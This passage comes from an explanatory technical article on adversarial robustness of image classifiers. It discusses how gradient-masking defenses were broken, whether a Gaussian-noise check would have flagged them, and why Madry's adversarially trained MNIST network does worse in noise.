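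Averaging the gradient over random arrangements was enough to defeat random resizing. The attackers didn't need all 12,528 arrangements, because a sample at each step gives a good enough average. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0% within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, about 8/255, even though they counted a success only if the network was wrong on all ten random draws.

In a separate note, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) reduced the accuracy of both Pixel Deflection and the guided denoiser to 0% with perturbations within 4/255. They attacked Pixel Deflection with PGD, using BPDA to handle the pixel swaps. Prakash et al. had not tested Pixel Deflection against PGD because they thought PGD did not scale well to large images.

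The guided denoiser has ordinary derivatives and didn't hide its gradients, so breaking it took no special technique. Unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together brought accuracy to 0%, and it could also make the network output any label the attackers chose, on every image. The denoiser's designers had not tested it with an attack that followed those gradients.

| Defense | Obstacle to gradient attacks | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy after the break | Budget for the break |
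|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | Rounding | Weak by the testers' own account | 0% | $L_2$, 1% of image length |
| JPEG compression | Rounding | Weak by the testers' own account | 0% | $L_2$, 1% of image length |
| Total variance minimization | Solver, random choice of pixels | 31–48% | 0% | $L_2$, 1% of image length |
| Pixel Deflection | Random pixel swaps | 81.5–98% | 0% | $L_\infty$, 4/255 |
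| Guided denoiser | None | 75% | 0% | $L_\infty$, 4/255 |
| Random resizing and padding | Random choice of arrangement | 33–81% | 0% | $L_\infty$, 8/255 |

The third column doesn't rank the defenses, since the attacks and budgets behind it differ.

### Why rounding stops a gradient but not an attack

Write $g$ for the filter and $E$ for the error set of the bare classifier. The defended classifier is wrong wherever the filtered image lands in $E$, so its error set is

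$$\hat E=\{x : g(x)\in E\}$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the defended classifier is the gradient of the bare one multiplied by the derivative of $g$. Rounding is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the product is zero and PGD never changes the input. However, a large enough change in the input still changes the output of $g$ by about the same amount, which is all an attack needs.

With eight levels, the steps are $\Delta=1/7\approx 0.143$ apart. Suppose an attacker raises a pixel value by $\eta=4/255\approx 0.016$. That is much less than a step, so most values round to the same level as before. But if the original values lie at no particular place between levels, a fraction $\eta/\Delta$ of them, about 11%, cross a threshold and jump by a whole step. The average change after rounding is

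$$\frac{\eta}{\Delta}\times\Delta=\eta$$

which is exactly the change before rounding. In an image with 268,203 values, the individual jumps average out very well. For a flat boundary that depends equally on all the values, the attack moves the image 8.1 towards the boundary, and rounding adds a random error of only about 0.045. This is also why the crude stand-in in BPDA works. The identity function has slope 1, and 1 is the average slope of the staircase.

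The effect on the error set is small for a similar reason. Rounding to eight levels moves an image by about 21 in the $L_2$ norm, far more than the attack budget of 2.6. But the rounding errors point in no particular direction relative to the boundary, so they move the image only about 0.04 perpendicular to it, as often towards the error set as away from it. Rounding therefore shifts the boundary very little compared with the attack budget.

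Rounding a noisy image acts like adding a little more noise. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the rounding errors have a standard deviation of 0.041 and raise the total noise level to about 0.108. An image with a 1% error rate under noise without rounding would have a rate of about 1.6% with it. A defense that rounds its inputs should therefore do slightly worse in noise than no defense, unless retraining makes up the difference.

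JPEG compression rounds the amount of detail at each scale instead of pixel values, and the same argument applies to most scales. The exception is very fine detail, where the amounts are often so small that they all round to zero, which erases a small adversarial change. An attacker can put the change into coarser detail instead, so removing fine detail increases the adversarial distance only if the attack depended on it.

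Random resizing differs in that each arrangement has its own error set, and a perturbation has to land in most of them at once. The success of the averaged attack shows that the sets overlap enough for this to be possible. They overlap because they all come from one classifier applied to slightly shifted copies of the same picture.

### The noise experiment

Gilmer and colleagues tested all six defenses at a range of noise levels, with ten trials for each point. Repeated trials matter because total variance minimization, Pixel Deflection and random resizing are randomized and can produce different outputs for the same noisy image.

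None of the six defenses improved accuracy in noise. The comparison network, an Inception-v3 trained on noisy images, did improve it, so the noisy photographs still contained usable information. During training, the researchers drew the noise level for each image uniformly at random between 0 and 0.4.

The same paper reports how much improvement is possible on a benchmark that applies Gaussian noise at five levels of severity. An ordinary Inception-v3 averaged 40.3% accuracy over the five levels, and the noise-trained one averaged 67.5%. On clean images they scored 75.9% and 74.2%. Noise therefore lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 36 percentage points and the noise-trained network's by about 7.

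The benchmark's public copies provide an accidental second test of JPEG compression. They are JPEG files, so running an ordinary classifier on them is nearly the same as running the JPEG defense on noisy images. The ordinary network averaged 36.6% accuracy on these files, compared with 40.3% when the researchers added the noise in memory. The compression setting may have differed from the defense's, and the two sets of images may differ in other ways. Still, compression was associated with slightly more errors, as expected from the rounding argument.

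How large an improvement would a real defense have shown? Take the figure of 60% accuracy at an $L_2$ distance of 2.6. In the half-space model, an image with no error within 2.6 has a noise error at $\sigma = 0.4$ of

$$\Phi(-2.6/0.4)\approx 4\times10^{-11}$$

so accuracy at that noise level should be at least 60%. The noise-trained network reached only 57% on the heaviest noise in the benchmark. If the half-space model held, then, a defense that was as good as this one looked would have been about as resistant to noise as a network trained for the purpose. No one could have overlooked that on the plot.

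Predictions from the $L_\infty$ claims are much looser. For a 299×299 color image, an $L_\infty$ perturbation of size 4/255 can have an $L_2$ norm anywhere from 0.016 to 8.1. A flat noise curve is therefore weaker evidence against the guided denoiser than against total variance minimization.

It is less obvious why total variance minimization, Pixel Deflection and the guided denoiser did no better in noise, since all three include a step meant to clean up images. These steps were probably too weak or too specialized to remove heavy Gaussian noise. The guided denoiser was trained only on adversarial changes of at most 16/255, or 0.06 per pixel value, and Prakash's team also tuned Pixel Deflection's wavelet step on adversarial images. So the check may have caught these defenses partly because they were poor at removing heavy noise. A better denoiser could greatly lower the error under noise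 while leaving the classifier just as open to attack, and the check would then give a false pass. Modern diffusion-based denoisers make this a serious possibility.

### Would the check have caught them in advance?

Gilmer and colleagues write that if the designers had run this analysis, they could have found that their methods "relied on vanishing gradients" and did not improve robustness.

The paper wrongly says that all six methods cause vanishing gradients. It cites the work of Athalye and colleagues, but that work didn't cover Pixel Deflection or the guided denoiser. Noise error also gives no information about gradients, because a defense that hides its gradients and a defense that does nothing would both produce a flat curve. The guided denoiser produced a flat curve even though its gradients were usable.

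The claim about robustness is more plausible, and the dates support it. Guo's filters appeared in 2017, before anyone had published BPDA, so their designers had no standard way to attack a non-differentiable filter, but they could have measured noise error in an afternoon. The theory connecting noise error to adversarial distance was in print by 2016, and Guo and colleagues cite it, though for another point. The check would have added little for the guided denoiser, because the attack that broke it was already standard.

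It is harder to say whether the designers would have drawn the right conclusion. They knew they were blocking gradients and considered this protection. A flat noise curve would have been evidence that the nearby errors were still there and that the defense depended on attackers not finding them. To someone who believed nobody could find them, this might not have looked like a failure. The designers also explained away other clues. In the tests of random resizing, going from one arrangement to 21 had already cut accuracy under the same attack method from 97.4% to 62.9%, and it would have been natural to wonder how much further 200 would reduce it.

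The bigger problem is the choice of defenses. The check flagged all six, but all six were already known to fail, so a test that flagged every defense, good or bad, would have scored just as well. Even if the six were a random sample of broken defenses, six out of six is compatible at 95% confidence with a true detection rate as low as 61%. They are also far from independent, since three come from one paper and all six are filters in front of a classifier.

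The missing number is how often a sound defense also fails to improve in noise. Call this rate $s$, and suppose that broken defenses always produce a flat curve and that one new defense in ten is sound. After a flat curve, the probability that the defense is sound is

$$\frac{0.1\,s}{0.1\,s+0.9}$$

If $s$ is 5%, this is about 0.6%, and the check is nearly decisive. If $s$ is 50%, it is about 5%, so the check has only halved it. If $s$ is 100%, it is the same as before the check. We can't tell from the ImageNet experiment which of these cases holds, because it included no sound defense.

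The researchers could not easily have included a robust ImageNet model because, as they explain, none was publicly available. The nearest candidates were networks trained on adversarial examples made in advance from several other networks, and these were only slightly more resistant to PGD. Other groups got similar results. In tests by Xie and colleagues, a network of this type had 0.2% accuracy under one iterative attack and 0.9% under another. The noise-trained network is not a substitute, since its low noise error follows directly from its training. The only sound defenses that Gilmer's team could test were adversarially trained networks for smaller images.

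By 2020 a suitable network for ImageNet existed. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) noted that the 2019 work had not evaluated a robust ImageNet classifier, and they tested an adversarially trained one on the same corruption benchmark. Compared with an ordinary network, it was slightly less accurate on elastic distortions and JPEG compression, and much less accurate on some other corruptions. They concluded that resistance to attack does not imply resistance to common corruptions. This conflicts with an earlier result by Kang and others, who found that adversarial training helped with elastic distortions and JPEG compression on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

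This is the closest thing to the missing test, but it isn't quite a false alarm for the noise check, because the benchmark also includes fog, blur and contrast changes. A robust network can do badly on those while doing well on Gaussian noise. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the 2019 paper did much better than an ordinary network on noise, but its accuracy on the most severe contrast change was 55%, compared with 86% for the ordinary one.

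The result is stronger evidence against a broader check that Gilmer and colleagues also recommend, in which designers report accuracy on the whole benchmark and others distrust any defense that does not improve it. A robust ImageNet network that loses accuracy on many of the corruptions could fail that check. Testing with Gaussian noise alone is safer, because the half-space argument applies to Gaussian noise but not to fog.

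## Networks trained on adversarial examples or on noise

The ImageNet experiment included no sound defense, but the same paper tested one on CIFAR-10. It was a network that Aleksander Madry and others released in 2017 after making it robust through adversarial training, using PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. This is the defense mentioned earlier as the only one whose results a third party had confirmed.

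Gilmer and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network and two networks they had trained on Gaussian noise, one at levels up to $\sigma = 0.1$ and the other up to $\sigma = 0.4$. The table gives accuracy on three other kinds of noise from the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark, averaged over the five severity levels. Shot noise imitates random variation in the number of photons a camera counts, speckle noise is stronger where the image is brighter, and impulse noise turns random pixel values fully dark or fully bright.

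| CIFAR-10 network | Shot noise | Speckle noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 62.8% | 53.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 82.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Trained on noise up to $\sigma = 0.1$ | 91.8% | 91.1% | 81.5% |
| Trained on noise up to $\sigma = 0.4$ | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.5% |

Adversarial training cut the error under shot noise from 40.7% to 17.2%. This understates the effect, because the adversarially trained network already misclassifies about 13% of clean images, compared with 5% for the ordinary network. Shot noise therefore adds about 36 percentage points of error to the ordinary network and about 4 to the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network also tolerated more Gaussian noise, on average, before misclassifying 1% of the noisy copies of an image.

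The network had never seen random noise in training. Its training attacks could move an image by at most 1.74 in the $L_2$ norm, and noise at $\sigma = 0.1$ moves it by 5.5. That the benefit extends so far is what one would expect if the boundary is roughly flat and training pushed all of it back. (It doesn't extend to fog or contrast changes.)

The best-confirmed defense of its time therefore passes the check. This is a single network, but it is the only evidence that any sound defense passes.

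### Does the link with noise hold up?

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, finding that the two are independent. They built a dataset of five broad animal classes from ImageNet, with 10,000 images in each, and trained several copies of ResNet-18. One copy had ordinary training. Four had adversarial training, each with a different attack, at budgets between 0.005 and 0.05 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Another copy trained on ten everyday perturbations, including Gaussian noise, rotation, colour changes and objects blocking part of the view.

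Their robustness score is accuracy on perturbed images divided by accuracy on clean ones. The ordinary network averaged 0.85 over the ten perturbations, and the adversarially trained ones averaged 0.84 or 0.85. They concluded from these scores that adversarial training does not improve robustness to common perturbations.

But large gains and losses cancel out in the average. On Gaussian noise alone, the ordinary network scored 0.81 and the four adversarially trained ones 0.91 to 0.96. With PGD training, the network lost 5% of its clean accuracy under noise instead of 19%, but it did worse than the ordinary network on contrast, translation and colour. An unchanged average over ten very different perturbations doesn't show independence, and the paper's own figures for Gaussian noise support the link that Gilmer and colleagues had claimed.

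The other half of their experiment is stronger evidence against the check. The network trained on all ten perturbations scored 0.96 on Gaussian noise, as high as any of the adversarially trained networks, so it would have passed the noise check if someone had offered it as a defense. Under PGD with full access to the model, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network and 0.42 for the PGD-trained one.

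### Training on the test noise

The CIFAR-10 table shows the same pattern. The network trained on noise up to $\sigma = 0.1$ beats the adversarially trained one on all three kinds of noise but resists PGD less well. It still resists PGD better than an ordinary network, so the noise training had some effect on nearby errors. Noise training mainly raised the noise level a network can tolerate, while adversarial training mainly raised the distance to the nearest error. The check therefore can't rank defenses, and a low error under noise is little evidence of adversarial robustness when the training data contained noise.

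Rusak and colleagues report ImageNet figures that show how much the two measures can differ. For each test image, they drew Gaussian noise in a random direction and scaled it up until the network made a mistake. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50, one fine-tuned on noise at $\sigma = 0.5$, and one fine-tuned against a second network that was continually trained to generate the most damaging noise it could add independently to each pixel.

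| ImageNet ResNet-50 | Median noise length before an error | Accuracy under attack, $L_2$ budget 0.12 | Accuracy under attack, $L_\infty$ budget 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Fine-tuned on Gaussian noise | 74.8 | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuned on worst-case noise | 136.7 | 50.1% | 28.6% |

In the half-space model, the distance to the nearest error grows in proportion to the noise an image can tolerate. The first step, from 39.0 to 74.8, came with a gain in robustness. The second step was nearly as large in proportion, but robustness rose by about one percentage point or less. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 58.1% and 58.5% accuracy under the same two attacks, close to its clean accuracy of 60.5%.

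Testing with a different kind of noise from the one used in training doesn't solve the problem. Laugros and colleagues found that a network trained on impulse noise alone scored 0.99 on Gaussian noise, and one trained on speckle noise scored 0.97. A small amount of noisy training data may be enough, too. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that adding noise to as little as 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data substantially lowered a network's loss on noisy test images. A developer who adds noise as routine data augmentation can therefore unintentionally make the check unreliable.

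The curve of loss against noise level sometimes shows that a network was trained on noise. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise at $\sigma = 0.05$ on every image. Its loss was lowest at a noise level just under 0.05 and rose on both sides, so the network did worse with less noise. They explain that noise at one level lands on a thin shell around the image, and training on the shell doesn't guarantee good performance inside it, where an attacker looks. An adversarially trained network showed no such dip. A curve that improves as the noise increases therefore strongly suggests noise training, but the absence of a dip doesn't rule it out. Training on half noisy and half clean images removed most of the effect, and drawing the noise level from a range, as the 2019 networks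 did, probably has a similar result.

### Why noise training leaves errors behind

Training on noise doesn't eliminate errors on noisy images. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks described earlier fit their noisy training images almost perfectly, so the difficulty is in generalizing to new images. ImageNet is harder still, and at $\sigma = 0.8$ a noise-trained network reached only 65.2% accuracy on the training images and 54.0% on the test images.

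If the shortage of photographs is to blame, noise training with much more data should also remove most of the nearby errors. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this on an artificial task for which they could generate unlimited images. Each image shows a curve, and the network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. After training on 66 million clean images, a network was right 98.75% of the time, but an attack with an $L_2$ budget of 0.15 cut this to 12.86%. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images removed about 90% of the adversarial errors. The remaining errors were mostly hard cases, close to the true dividing line between crossing and not crossing.

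This result is unsurprising given the half-space formula. At $\sigma = 0.08$, one of the training noise levels, an image whose nearest error is 0.15 away has a noise error of 3%. Once training brings an image's noise error below 3%, a flat boundary must be more than 0.15 away, which is further than the attacker can reach. On CIFAR-10, no one has enough training photographs to bring the noise error of most images that low in heavy noise.

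A budget of 0.15 is also small. Suppose training on noise brings the noise error of a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma = 0.1$ down to 1%, which puts a flat boundary at an $L_2$ distance of 0.23. If the classifier gives all pixel values equal weight, this is an $L_\infty$ distance of

$$\frac{0.23}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx 0.004\approx\frac{1}{255}$$

Noise training could therefore succeed completely by its own standard and still leave the network with no accuracy under attack at the usual budget of 8/255. The link between error under noise and vulnerability to attack could still hold, because training would have moved the boundary, but not nearly far enough to resist attacks of that size.

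### Measurements on newer networks

Most current work on robust models reports accuracy under attack but not under noise. In the fullest recent exception, *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models on seven datasets by thirteen methods and tested each image with 100 random perturbations. Their scores count only the images that a model gets right without noise. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in Gaussian noise of "radius" 0.1, the ordinary network stayed correct 44.2% of the time, a noise-trained one 83.4% and a PGD-trained one 94.5%.

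For every network in this comparison, the results for Gaussian noise at radius 0.08 almost equal those for uniform noise at radius 0.1. This would happen if the Gaussian draws had a standard deviation equal to the radius and were then clipped at the radius. On this reading, Gaussian noise at radius 0.1 has a noise level of about 0.07 rather than 0.1.

Here the adversarially trained network comes out ahead of the noise-trained one, the reverse of the 2019 result. There are two reasons. One is that Zhang's team kept the training noise within 8/255, so the test noise was about three times as strong as anything the noise-trained network had seen. The other is the scoring. Multiplying each score by the model's clean accuracy gives a rough figure for all test images (it leaves out the few that noise happens to correct):

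| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 59% | 42% | 29% |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 86% | 78% | 66% |
| PGD-trained | 83.8% | 81% | 79% | 77% |

The ranking of the two trained networks now depends on the noise level. Both do far better than the ordinary network at all three levels, so both would pass the check. But under AutoAttack at 8/255, the PGD-trained network kept 46.3% accuracy, while a ResNet-18 trained on uniform noise kept 0%.

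A more elaborate kind of noise training, which draws 20 noisy copies of each training image and concentrates on those with the highest loss, gave even more misleading results. A ResNet-18 trained this way had 33% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. In uniform noise at radius 0.1, it stayed correct 79% of the time, compared with 62% for the ordinary network. A tester who used only PGD and the noise check would have believed the defense worked, but AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

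A drop in clean accuracy can also make the check wrongly flag a defense that improves robustness. Zhang and colleagues took ViT-Large, a large vision transformer pretrained on other images, and trained it on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, it classified 98.5% of clean images correctly, and 92.1% of those stayed correct under uniform noise of radius 0.1 (a noise level of about 0.06). PGD training raised the share that stayed correct to 98.3% but lowered clean accuracy to 87.9%. As a result, the error under noise over all test images rose from about 9% to about 14%, even though accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 43%.

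This is likely to matter for many robust models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. Where the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture was known, the robust models were 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

The half-space formula assumes a correctly classified starting point, so counting only the images that each model gets right without noise fits the theory better, but it introduces a bias. The PGD-trained transformer gets about 11% more of the clean images wrong, and if those were the ones most easily misclassified under noise, excluding them could explain its whole improvement. That couldn't explain the ResNet-18's whole improvement, because noise made the ordinary network misclassify more than half of the images it had classified correctly. A fairer comparison would use only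 images that both models classify correctly, and more noise for networks that already tolerate it well.

On ImageNet the evidence is worse for the check. Rusak and colleagues tested networks on many corruptions and reported Gaussian noise separately. In that noise, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 29.3% accuracy and an adversarially trained one 20.5%. Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the whole gap, because the ordinary network kept 39% of its clean accuracy and the robust one only 34%. For a larger pair based on ResNet-152, accuracy in noise was 35.7% for the ordinary network and 35.2% for the robust one. The check would flag both robust networks on either the strong or the weak reading.

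Rusak's team used the benchmark's JPEG files, and compression is known to distort results on noisy images. But the images were still recognizable, since the noise-trained networks in the same study scored 58% to 67% on them. The noise level is a stronger reason for caution. The benchmark's Gaussian noise ranges from $\sigma = 0.08$ to $\sigma = 0.38$, and even the mildest moves an ImageNet photograph by about 31 in the $L_2$ norm. The robust networks may still do better in weaker noise, where the half-space model is more likely to hold.

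## A robust MNIST network that does worse in noise

Madry's group also released an adversarially trained network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in white on a black background. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels with one brightness value per pixel, so it is a point in 784 dimensions. Unlike the group's CIFAR-10 network, which passes the noise check, the MNIST network fails it badly, even though years of attacks have shown it to be only slightly less robust than the group claimed.

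### How robust the network is

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained the network against a forty-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is almost a third of the way from black to white and nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The network classifies 98.8% of clean images correctly. The strongest attack in the paper, which ran 100 PGD steps from each of 20 random starting points, reduced the network's accuracy to 89.3%.

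The group then invited outsiders to find stronger attacks. The leaderboard that Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) kept for their *MNIST Challenge* starts in November 2017 with a PGD attack using 50 restarts, which reduced the network's accuracy to 89.62%. The best entry, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%. The Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 88.25%. If the network had merely masked its gradients, the Square attack should have done far better than PGD, but it lowered accuracy by less than one and a half percentage points more.

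Failed attacks do not prove that a network has no nearby errors, and the exact results are for other MNIST networks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) applied the same adversarial training to a network with only 24 neurons in each of its three layers. It used a program that either finds an error within a given distance or proves there is none. The program finished on both the trained network and an ordinary one for 35 combinations of an image and a wrong label. In those cases, adversarial training raised the average $L_\infty$ distance to the nearest error from 0.039 to 0.165. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gave exact results for a whole test set, though at a budget of only 0.1. Its classifier had an error within that budget for 4.38% of the images and provably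 had none for the rest.

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) has since proved 70.5% of the images safe at the full budget of 0.3 on another adversarially trained network. These proofs don't apply to the released network, but they show that adversarial training on MNIST can remove nearby errors rather than hide them. Together with the leaderboard, they make it very likely that the released network's robustness is real.

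### Results in noise

Gilmer and colleagues compared the network with an ordinary one on four kinds of random change.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, probability 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise in 100 principal components, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 63.3% | 47.1% |
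| Random spatial distortion | 89.5% | 93.2% |

Pepper noise sets randomly chosen pixels to an extreme value. Noise can also be confined to the first 100 principal components, the directions in which the digits vary most, so that it looks more like smudged strokes than static. Spatial distortion shifts pixels along a random flow without changing their brightness values, so the digit looks stretched.

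In Gaussian noise, the adversarially trained network had an error rate of 21.8%, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary network. Differences in clean accuracy account for less than one percentage point of this gap. Under either interpretation of the noise check, a tester would have distrusted the defense.

The result for principal components is harder to interpret. The ordinary network's error rate rose from 3.1% to 36.7% when the noise was confined to those directions. If the network's boundary were flat, confining the noise could only reduce the part that points towards the boundary, so the error rate could not rise. Either this network's boundary is also far from flat, or the researchers rescaled the noise after projecting it. The robust network still did worse than the ordinary one, as it did with the other kinds of noise.

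Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found a smaller difference in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They searched for the smallest Gaussian noise that would make each network fail. The median length of that noise was 5.2 for an ordinary network and 5.4 for the adversarially trained one. The two studies' results need not agree, because this search records the first failure it finds rather than the failure rate, and the studies used different ordinary networks. By this measure, the adversarially trained network does no worse than the ordinary one, but it lacks the large improvement that the check requires.

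### Thresholding

Mądry and colleagues had already found a likely cause when they inspected the network's weights. Its first layer has 32 filters, each of which could combine the pixels in a small patch. After adversarial training only three of them did anything, and each of those three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter takes one pixel value $x$ and computes

$$\max(0,\;\alpha x-\beta)$$

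The output is zero until $x$ passes the threshold $\beta/\alpha$. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) report that the released network's thresholds are about 0.3 for two of the filters and 0.7 for the third. An attacker who may raise a black pixel only to 0.3 therefore cannot get a signal through any of these filters. White pixels are less well protected, because lowering one to 0.7 weakens the signal, but this doesn't switch off the filters with a threshold of 0.3.

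Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, explain why this works so well on MNIST. They study artificial data in which every coordinate is either −1 or +1. Replacing each coordinate with its sign undoes any change smaller than 1, because a change that small can't move a coordinate past zero. A classifier that first replaces coordinates with their signs is therefore as accurate under such an attack as on clean data. In their model, a single training example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error under any attack of that size, whereas no linear classifier can withstand attacks larger than a small fraction of that size.

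MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, so the theory should roughly apply. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds and trained it on clean images. The resulting network was nearly as robust to perturbations of up to 0.1 as the best networks of the time. When they also used adversarial training, the thresholds greatly reduced the number of training images needed. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take all values. This probably explains why the same training method gives opposite results on the two datasets. Thresholds don't help on CIFAR-10, so the network has to become robust in some other way, which also helps in noise.

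Reports differ somewhat on how much thresholding achieves by itself at the full budget of 0.3. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that an ordinary network with its inputs rounded to black or white had an error rate of at most 11.4% under an iterative gradient attack, about as low as that of Madry's network. Schott and colleagues used a wider range of attacks and reduced a similar network's accuracy to 64%, compared with 88% for Madry's. Madry and colleagues tried to build the learned tricks in by hand, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Some of the gap probably comes from the grey edges of pen strokes, which an attacker can push across a threshold. Thresholding seems to provide much of the robustness, but adversarial training of the later layers adds to it.

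### A per-pixel limit and Gaussian noise

One idealized network first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, which still rounds to black. Changing all 784 pixels at once doesn't help, because each one rounds back.

Gaussian noise has no such limit. At $\sigma = 0.3$, the chance that a black pixel crosses the threshold is

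$$\Phi(-0.5/0.3)\approx 4.8\%$$

In an all-black image, about 37 of the 784 pixels turn white. The chance that none do is around $10^{-17}$, so almost every noisy image contains changes that the attacker could not make. The network's robustness at 0.3 does not determine how it will label such an image.

The noise level matters a great deal. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a pixel would have to move by five standard deviations to flip, so only about one all-black image in 4,000 would contain any flipped pixels. The idealized network would do as well in noise as on clean images. Gilmer and colleagues give results for only one level of Gaussian noise, so the released network may do no worse than an ordinary one in weaker noise.

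This explains why thresholding offers little protection in heavy noise, but not why the network does worse than an ordinary one. The likely reason lies in the single-weight filters. A normal filter adds up a patch of pixels, and independent noise partly cancels in the sum. A filter that looks at one pixel passes its noise straight on. The next step in Madry's network, called max-pooling, keeps only the largest value in each block of four pixels. With the learned threshold of 0.3, noise at $\sigma = 0.3$ carries each black pixel over with probability 15.9%, so the chance that at least one pixel in a block crosses is

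$$1-(1-0.159)^4\approx 50\%$$

Half of the blocks in an empty background would therefore produce some signal. Under an attack with a budget of 0.3, none would.

Pepper noise is even harsher because it can turn a black pixel fully white. Spatial distortion mostly moves existing strokes without adding bright specks to the background, which may be why the network performs so well on it.

### Was the check wrong?

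This could be called a false alarm, because the noise check casts doubt on a claim that holds for about 88% of the test images. The network's makers claimed only that it resists changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Tramèr and Boneh defend the network on these grounds. They call other researchers' accusation that it overfits to one norm "somewhat unfair", since it does exactly what its makers trained it to do.

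Gilmer and colleagues call MNIST a special case in which the network violates the half-space model. But they also take the result as a warning that a defense can overfit to one norm, which would mean the check revealed a real weakness. They suggest that researchers test defenses on other kinds of change.

Attacks under other norms confirm that the weakness exists. Schott and colleagues let an attacker change up to 12 pixels by any amount. The ordinary network kept 19% accuracy and Madry's kept none, and for half of the images, changing four pixels or fewer was enough to fool Madry's. Madry's network had a modest advantage under an $L_2$ budget of 1.5, keeping 35% accuracy to the ordinary network's 8%. Tramèr and Boneh trained their own copy of Madry's network and found almost no advantage at an $L_2$ budget of 2, with 11.3% accuracy against 8.5% for an ordinary network. Sharma and Chen (2017),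 in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, had earlier fooled the network with changes that exceeded 0.3 on some pixels but were hard to see.

None of these attacks breaks the original $L_\infty$ claim, but Mądry and colleagues had also written that the network "retains significant resistance" to $L_2$ attacks and has quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. They had tested this with PGD. Schott and colleagues then used the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final labels, and found errors at a median $L_2$ distance of 1.4, about the same as turning two black pixels white.

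Thresholding had masked the gradient. Below the threshold a filter's output is flat, so the gradient doesn't show that raising a black pixel further would switch the filter on. This doesn't hinder an attacker limited to 0.3 per pixel, who can't switch the filter on anyway. An $L_2$ attacker can concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels, but PGD has no gradient to identify which ones. On Tramèr and Boneh's copy of the network, PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 2 left 78.1% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack left 14.0%. The noise check is meant to catch false claims of robustness like the one PGD's result would support, and it would have caught this one.

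Measurements by Schott and colleagues suggest a more general pattern. They tested several other classifiers, including two versions of a classifier that learns to generate each digit and picks the class that best reproduces the image. The table gives the median size of the smallest change that caused an error.

| Classifier | Gaussian noise, $L_2$ length | Attack, $L_2$ | Attack, $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
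| Ordinary network with rounded inputs | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary network | 5.2 | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Madry's network | 5.4 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| Generative, with rounded inputs | 5.6 | 1.3 | 0.44 |
| Generative | 10.9 | 2.3 | 0.23 |

Tolerance of noise rises almost in proportion to the $L_2$ distance. Both are about twice as large for the generative classifier as for the ordinary network, as expected if the boundaries were roughly flat. The $L_\infty$ distances have no such relation to noise. Rounding the inputs of an ordinary network raised its $L_\infty$ distance fourfold but lowered its tolerance of noise by a third. A sixth classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, fits the $L_2$ pattern less well. Its $L_2$ distance was only 1.5, but for more than half of the images, no amount of noise caused an error. The attack distances are upper limits, since better attacks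 might find closer errors.

On MNIST, the noise check seems to work as a test of $L_2$ robustness, but it is unreliable for claims about $L_\infty$ robustness. A network can be robust in one norm and not the other. Tramèr and Boneh's network trained against $L_2$ attacks kept 71.8% accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 2 but only 0.4% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. When they trained one network against $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks together, it resisted all three on only 52.4% of the images.

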